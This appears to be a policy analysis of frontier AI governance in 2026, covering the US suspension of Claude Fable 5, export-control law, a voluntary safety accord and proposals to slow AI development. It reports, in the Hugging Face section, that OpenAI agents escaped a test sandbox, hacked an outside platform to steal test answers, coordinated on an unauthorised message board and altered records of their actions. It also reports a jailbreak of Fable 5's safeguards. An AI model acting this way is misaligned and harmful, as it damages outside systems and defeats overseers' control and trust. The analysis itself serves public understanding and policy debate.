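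Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but thought the caution was justified. The publicity surely helped Anthropic, though that doesn't mean the company invented the danger. The tests by the AI Security Institute and Mozilla are better evidence of whether the danger was real than guesses about Anthropic's motives.

### Resilience or restriction

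Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that society should deal with catastrophic risks from AI mainly by building resilience. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic new policies. If they are right, severe restrictions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do more harm than good, partly by increasing inequality. On this view, governments should help people repair software and punish those who break into it, rather than try to limit what models can do.

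Several facts about Mythos support them. The OpenBSD flaw had existed for 27 years, and fixing it protects users from attackers whether or not they use AI. Anthropic itself advises defenders to take familiar measures, such as adding a second login step and using safer default settings, which help even before a patch exists. Restricting access also kept the model from many defenders. By June about 200 organisations had access, including some of the world's richest companies, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools.

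Withholding the model could not have worked for long either. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI warned about Astra in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI then added its own safeguards, so criminals did not automatically gain an unrestricted equivalent, but a less careful company could have released one.

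The repair figures are the best evidence for holding back Mythos Preview. Resilience takes time to build, and volunteers had fixed about an eighth of the reported flaws after seven months of the project. If Anthropic had released the model without safeguards in April, attackers could have used it while almost all the flaws were still open. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to adopt AI slowly, but a criminal group can start using a new tool before the rest of the economy does.

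Nobody knows how many attacks the delay prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model immediately. Still, the case suggests that briefly restricting a model while fixing the flaws it finds works better than doing either alone. More time would have achieved little without more people to write and check patches. Anthropic's credits for using its models were worth 25 times its donations to open-source security groups, which seems a poor balance when finding flaws was already easier than fixing them.

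Mythos is a weaker test of the argument against limiting capability itself, because Anthropic kept improving the model. Anthropic restricted access for nine weeks and has restricted certain uses since then. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of that and still oppose a capability ceiling.

### Doubts about the next models

Some employees of these companies now doubt that safeguards like Fable 5's will be enough for the next models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests have shown them to be hard to contain or control. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

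Staff are also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would stop customers from misusing them, as withholding Mythos Preview did. It would do much less about a model that acts against its developers' intentions, because the company's engineers would still run the model with access to the company's code and computers. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

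## How the US government suspended Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it. The order also covered Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gave to vetted partners. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. This is the first known case of a government taking a widely used frontier model out of service. In an executive order signed ten days earlier, President Trump had expressly declined to create a licensing system for AI.

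### The executive order of 2 June

Trump spent the first year of his second term removing AI safety rules, but Mythos Preview's skill at hacking alarmed the White House. Anthropic had initially withheld the model for the same reason. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that officials began to consider vetting new models, and that the Commerce Department made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had a testing partnership with Anthropic.

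A draft order from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump cancelled the draft, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former AI czar, secured a 30-day limit and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory.

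The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government up to 30 days to examine such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The scheme covered only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was dangerous because of its knowledge of biology.

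One clause states that nothing in the scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, note that companies would face no penalties for declining to take part, though they might find it harder to win government contracts. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, long before the agencies' deadline for producing the test.

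### From a warning to a shutdown in one day

Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times about the planned release and that nobody had objected.

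Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or making it available to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term includes everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to let a German engineer on a work visa in its San Francisco office use the model she was helping to build.

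Anthropic already blocked users inside China, but a user's location doesn't reveal their nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that many people also reach a model indirectly, through an employer's software that sends requests automatically. To comply, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of everyone behind those requests, and the order took effect immediately.

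### Export law and remote access

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose an export licence requirement on a single company without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but none had been nearly as broad as this one.

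The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. This second power was an odd basis for the rule because the rule also covered people from other countries, including Canada and Denmark.

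It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

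The government's best answer is probably that a foreign company could acquire some of the technology through distillation, by training its own model on Fable 5's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because export rules let foreigners in the United States receive a program in compiled, machine-readable form, even though a skilled person can, with much work, reconstruct some of the source code from it.

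Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The lawsuit therefore ended without a ruling on whether the department has this power.

### What the government disclosed

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, though it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

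Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that many weaker models found the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

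The government's account came mostly from Sacks and unnamed officials, who gave different reasons. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's claim that officials asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Sacks said the restriction would end once Anthropic had fixed the weakness. But in Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Another source said the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed Fable 5.

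Each reason requires a different remedy. Anthropic could fix a safeguard, but it could not secure the government's computers. A better filter on Fable 5 would not have stopped a Chinese group from accessing Mythos. Without written reasons, Anthropic could not know when it had done enough.

### How the suspension ended

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick a letter asking what tests the decision rested on, whether other models had the same ability, what would have to change before access returned, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). More than 100 senior American and allied security experts also called for an end to the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

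Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on an approved list. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The version with fewer safeguards returned before the one built for the public because the government knew who would be using it.

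The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had led to the shutdown, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

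Anthropic also made several commitments. It would give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious weaknesses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for rating a jailbreak, which is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft scale has four criteria:

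1. How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do.
2. How many kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little work it takes to turn it into an attack.
4. How easily other people could find or obtain it.

Officials could have used a scale like this on 11 June. Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first criterion, judging by Anthropic's evidence. But the companies that drafted the scale have their own models or investments to protect, so a government should be wary of adopting it unchanged.

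### A fast decision with few safeguards

The US government acted within about a day of Amazon's call. The European Commission began inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic in August and months later had still not opened a formal investigation. A regulator that takes months to act could do little about a model that criminals are already using. The US government also reversed its decision in under three weeks, far faster than Britain could change its limit on embryo research.

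It is less clear who assessed the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. No other department had reviewed the decision, and Kessler said none had to, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications.

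Anthropic had 90 minutes' warning, and its customers had none. The company could apply for a licence or go to court, but it didn't know what the objection was, so an application would have been of little use. Anthropic also had strong reasons to settle because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale.

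Users abroad had even less say. The Next Web (2026) reports that NATO and several European governments lost access without notice, and that the White House said there was "zero chance" of granting Britain's request for an exemption. Some of these users had been searching their own software for flaws, so the order interrupted defensive work in allied countries. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes politicians from very different parties, including Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, demanding that Europe depend less on American AI.

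Some of the damage continued after the order ended. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the institute did not get access to the next Mythos model in September, although similar American organisations did. Researchers at the University of Surrey want allied governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other, since a contract with a company does not protect access if the company's own government blocks it.

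### Whether a government should be able to block a model

The government's decision is easier to defend without hindsight. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, differing only in their safeguards, and a trusted company had just reported a gap in those safeguards. Officials could not know that evening whether the gap led to anything worse, and an attack on a hospital, unlike a suspension, could not be reversed. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a lawyer calls a sweeping suspension the conservative choice because the government can stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

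That reasoning would justify a short pause after almost any report, and there will be more reports. Anthropic says that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that the same standard would halt every new release in the industry. Officials also took no action against comparable models. One official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set, but Axios had reported weeks earlier that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities.

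The unequal treatment added to suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had already declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) says the export power had at least a plausible legal framework, but that Congress must set proper standards if Washington is going to switch models on and off.

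Anthropic objected to the order but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, Amodei had argued for such a power, based on outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism. He later included it in his proposed legislation. Such a law would have required officials to show Anthropic the evidence and explain why GPT-5.5 could stay on sale.

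Opponents of any blocking power fear regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules and smaller ones cannot afford to follow them. Sacks objected to licensing on these grounds. Blocking a model also takes it away from defenders and everyone else who was using it well. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in TheZvi's *The Once And Future Fable #2*, complained that the government had just made his world "dumber". An administration with a grudge could also abuse a statutory power as easily as any other, unless courts or independent assessors can stop it.

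These are good reasons to keep such a power narrow. But the US government blocked a model in June without a licensing law, and gave the company fewer protections than a reasonable statute would. Opponents of a licensing law would also have to persuade Congress to bar the use of export controls on models. Otherwise, the realistic alternative to a written procedure is that the government blocks models by letter again.

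The threat of a letter has already made voluntary cooperation less voluntary. On 26 June, at officials' request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes this as a response to pressure from the administration. When a congressman asked in July what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order.

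Officials presented the testing scheme to the leading companies in early August. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that developers may submit a model up to 30 days before public release and that the threshold is classified. The government did not publish the rules, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. The secrecy gives some support to Sacks's fear about large companies, even though the scheme is not a licence.

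### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short voluntary agreement on AI safety. "Super intelligence" was simply Trump's new name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that they accepted:

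1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This includes making sure that they don't break into other people's systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

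The first layer responds to incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta escaped their tests and got into outside systems. The third layer goes further than California's SB 53, which doesn't require an outside audit. But the accord creates no legal duties, whereas California can fine a company that ignores its own safety framework. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

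Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the public's need to trust that the technology works as intended. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start". The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow but doesn't commit anyone to them.

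Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, had already criticised the voluntary approach in June. He welcomed Trump's executive order as a step in the right direction but told CGTN (2026) that the government needed the power to block dangerous releases. The accord does not give the government that power. It leaves the decision to company boards, so much depends on whether directors act on what their safety staff tell them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

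## Proposals to slow the pace of frontier AI

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capability could then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

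The signers did not ask any company to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the policy specialist Peter Wildeford, they wanted the option to slow down later, with third-party support. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that separating the preparation from the slowdown allowed many more people to sign. This separation also made the letter a weaker commitment than the one Paul Berg and his colleagues made in 1974, when they named the experiments they would stop doing.

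The signers included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was missing. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison (2026). An early count that Mowshowitz reproduces found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI operations. The letter therefore can't show what a typical employee thinks, but many of the people who run the research had signed it.

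Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies turned to the government. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Both will still race, because racing puts a company ahead if its rival slows down and keeps it from falling behind if its rival races. A promise to slow down does little to change this unless each company can check that the other is keeping it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that.

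### The attack on Hugging Face

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models escaped from a sealed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its test was responsible.

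The attack was also much larger than it first seemed. METR, which reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Some tried to delete or alter records of their actions. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

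Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and long a proponent of faster AI development, said the security incident was the first he had felt "viscerally". He said OpenAI had paused its model training, and that companies might have to slow down to give society time to harden its defences.

The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for instructions could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take control of computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, and the attack itself is stronger evidence because it showed that a leading company could lose track of hundreds of its own agents for days.

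### The pause that nobody took in 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signers wanted the companies to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused to pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No major company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

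The 2023 letter had no test for whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4", and few of its signers ran the laboratories it asked to stop. Amodei thinks it also came too early. In his view, the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act independently in any coherent way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. He compares such work to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine" for research on these dangers.

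He has a point about the research, but a pause in 2023 could also have given governments time to write rules and hire people who understood the technology. "Pacing the Frontier," which the employees signed three years later, said that the world still lacked the tools for a slowdown.

### Amodei's September and November plans

In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the attack on Hugging Face. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

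1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work within the company with access close to an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
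3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to the embedded evaluators, who have since begun work. The White House Accord encouraged similar checks at other companies.

On 30 November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of the detail:

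1. **Risk assessment.** A company must assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and must publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, must test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company must accept them.
4. **A speed limit.** A new model with significantly greater capabilities may not help improve future models until a waiting period has passed. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
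5. **Pacing the frontier.** Progress in capability must not run ahead of safety. Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary.

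### Waiting periods, compute caps and proof of safety

A waiting period lets a company train new models but requires its engineers to keep using older ones for their research. Suppose a company finishes a better model every 30 days and each one speeds up research by 5%. With a 60-day wait, the engineers are always two models behind. They work about 9% more slowly, so research that would have taken a year takes about five weeks longer.

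If each new model sped up research by 30% instead, being two models behind would reduce their research speed by about 41%. A waiting period therefore slows research most when AI is accelerating it most, which is when Amodei wants a brake. He compares it to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running out of control.

It is hard to decide when a waiting period for safety testing should begin, because companies save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the company send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from a checkpoint's exact weights. If anyone changed the weights, the code would no longer match. The wait would begin when the auditor received the hash, and until it ended, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing.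 The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for example to stop a model that was already causing damage.

Under this proposal, the company could continue training during the wait. If the rule stopped training too, developers would have a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. The rule also needs a definition of a "substantially more capable" model, so the problem of measuring capability remains. An auditor can easily count the days but has to rely on tests to decide which models must wait.

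Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, would rather limit the computing power that a company uses for AI research. A company with 100,000 chips might be allowed to use 20,000 of them for experiments that could improve its models and the rest to serve customers. Such a cap would slow research immediately, whether or not the company had a new model. Research would slow by less than the cut in computing power, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first and look for methods that need less computing power. An inspector would also have to tell research from other work. A company could describe an experiment as safety research even if it expected the result to make its models more capable, and often the experiment would serve both purposes.

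The other approach would let a developer train or deploy a model only after presenting an adequate safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. This approach addresses danger directly, while limits on time or chips rely on proxies for it. Companies with good safeguards could move faster than careless ones, so developers would have a reason to improve their safeguards.

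Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment isn't ready to support government decisions to block models. Regulators would face contested judgements about almost every model. Even METR, in its October review, could offer only a best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. Regulators might block every frontier model if they demanded strong proof of low risk, or none if they accepted arguments like Anthropic's. Lifland still wants governments to have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own risks.

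A legislature could combine waiting periods, compute caps and safety cases. A waiting period or a compute cap would slow every developer by a predictable amount while researchers work on better safety cases. Holding back a clearly harmless model would be wasteful, but nobody can yet reliably identify which powerful models are harmless.

### How much time the waits would buy

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI research might speed up as AI takes over more of it. Lifland used it to estimate how long Amodei's measures would delay the point when AI fully automates AI research and the later point when it can do nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock separately ran the project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

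| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The later milestones are delayed by more than the length of the wait because delays accumulate. A research team that has fallen behind finishes its next model late, so it is also late to start using that model for research. The delays are still short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

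Lifland estimated that the six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers could continue their other experiments during those weeks, and they already had strong models to help them. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, since a six-week delay could lose Anthropic customers without giving the world much more time.

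These estimates depend on generous assumptions. Lifland assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every model improvement, however small. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, and Congress is unlikely to pass it by January. The estimates for the 14-day wait depend on it staying in place the whole time AI is taking over AI research, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

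The figures are also medians of wide distributions, and Lifland calls them highly uncertain. The two analyses agree fairly well, but they use the same model, so they probably share its mistakes. They are stronger evidence that the delay would last months than that it would last exactly 126 days.

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. On these estimates, his proposed waiting period falls well short of his goal, and the 14-day version would add only about a tenth of a year.

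### Self-interest and capture

Many people distrust a plan for slowing down AI when it comes from the head of a company that sells AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made this argument. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observes that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay the sale. Anthropic went public in November. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the wait to hurt the company much.

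Delaying the training run looks like better evidence of sincerity because it used up part of Anthropic's lead. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on a discussion forum in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and already planned to use its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing the company's earlier training schedule with how it used its computers during those weeks.

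Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR can't. That was a strong objection to September's voluntary arrangement, but the November plan would give evaluators a legal right to be inside the company and let the government block a model. Until Congress passes such a law, the evaluators depend mainly on publicity and the company's goodwill.

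Regulatory capture is a related worry, but the waiting period would apply to models that advance the frontier, so it would hold back the leading companies most and let slower rivals catch up. Amodei also opposes letting a federal law override most stricter state laws or protect companies that comply with it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points. A company that mainly wanted protection from regulation would probably have asked for the opposite. Legislators should still be wary of letting Anthropic define "significantly greater capabilities", since that definition would decide which models have to wait.

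### Antitrust law

American antitrust law makes it risky for rival AI companies to agree on a slowdown. If competitors jointly restrict what they produce, customers may get less for their money, whatever the competitors' motives. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Public evidence that the companies support a slowdown does not prove that they agreed to one, but their lawyers would have good reason to worry about further meetings to discuss it.

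If AI companies agree to slow development, claiming that the agreement improves safety may not be enough to defend it under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that banned members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous designs. The court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen competition, and an industry could not decide for itself that competition was harmful.

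AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and argues that companies can hold properly structured safety talks without an exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes a debate over whether existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel.

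AI companies can probably cooperate without breaking antitrust law in easy cases, such as sharing information about a security flaw. An agreement to hold back better models for 90 days carries far more legal risk because it restricts the product itself. A compulsory waiting period would largely avoid this problem, since each company would be obeying the law rather than a deal with its rivals. It would also let elected officials set the length of the wait, and they have less to gain from weak competition than the companies do.

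### Competition with China

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60-to-90-day wait delayed American progress by 3.5 to 5 months while Chinese companies continued at full speed, it could use up about 30% to 80% of that lead. For someone who thinks an authoritarian government must not build the most powerful AI first, that is a lot of the lead to give up for a delay of a few months.

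The calculation probably overstates the loss. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, including by training their own models on those models' answers, so delaying American models would also slow Chinese developers somewhat. Better security would make it harder to steal a model's weights. Amodei wants the United States to protect its lead through stricter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and to use part of that lead for safety. In his November essay he also welcomed a new hotline through which the American and Chinese governments can report AI incidents to each other.

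A hotline can help during an emergency, but it doesn't oblige the United States or China to slow down. Tighter chip controls could also make China distrust American proposals for a joint slowdown. Amodei wants both to maintain the controls and to seek cooperation, which may be possible, though each makes the other harder.

### What delay costs people now alive

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown could also reduce many people's savings.

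The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the medical side of this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Most of them will die within decades if nothing changes, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's. They would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone instead, building it increases their expected remaining life as long as:

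(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which means p < 97%.

This compares building superintelligence with never building it. The best time to build it depends on how quickly safety improves, because waiting a year may lower the risk, but some people will die during that year. The table below uses a simple version of the calculation, with the same life expectancies and constant death rates.

| Risk of extinction if launched now | Risk falls by 1% of its value each year | By 10% each year | By 50% each year |
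|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
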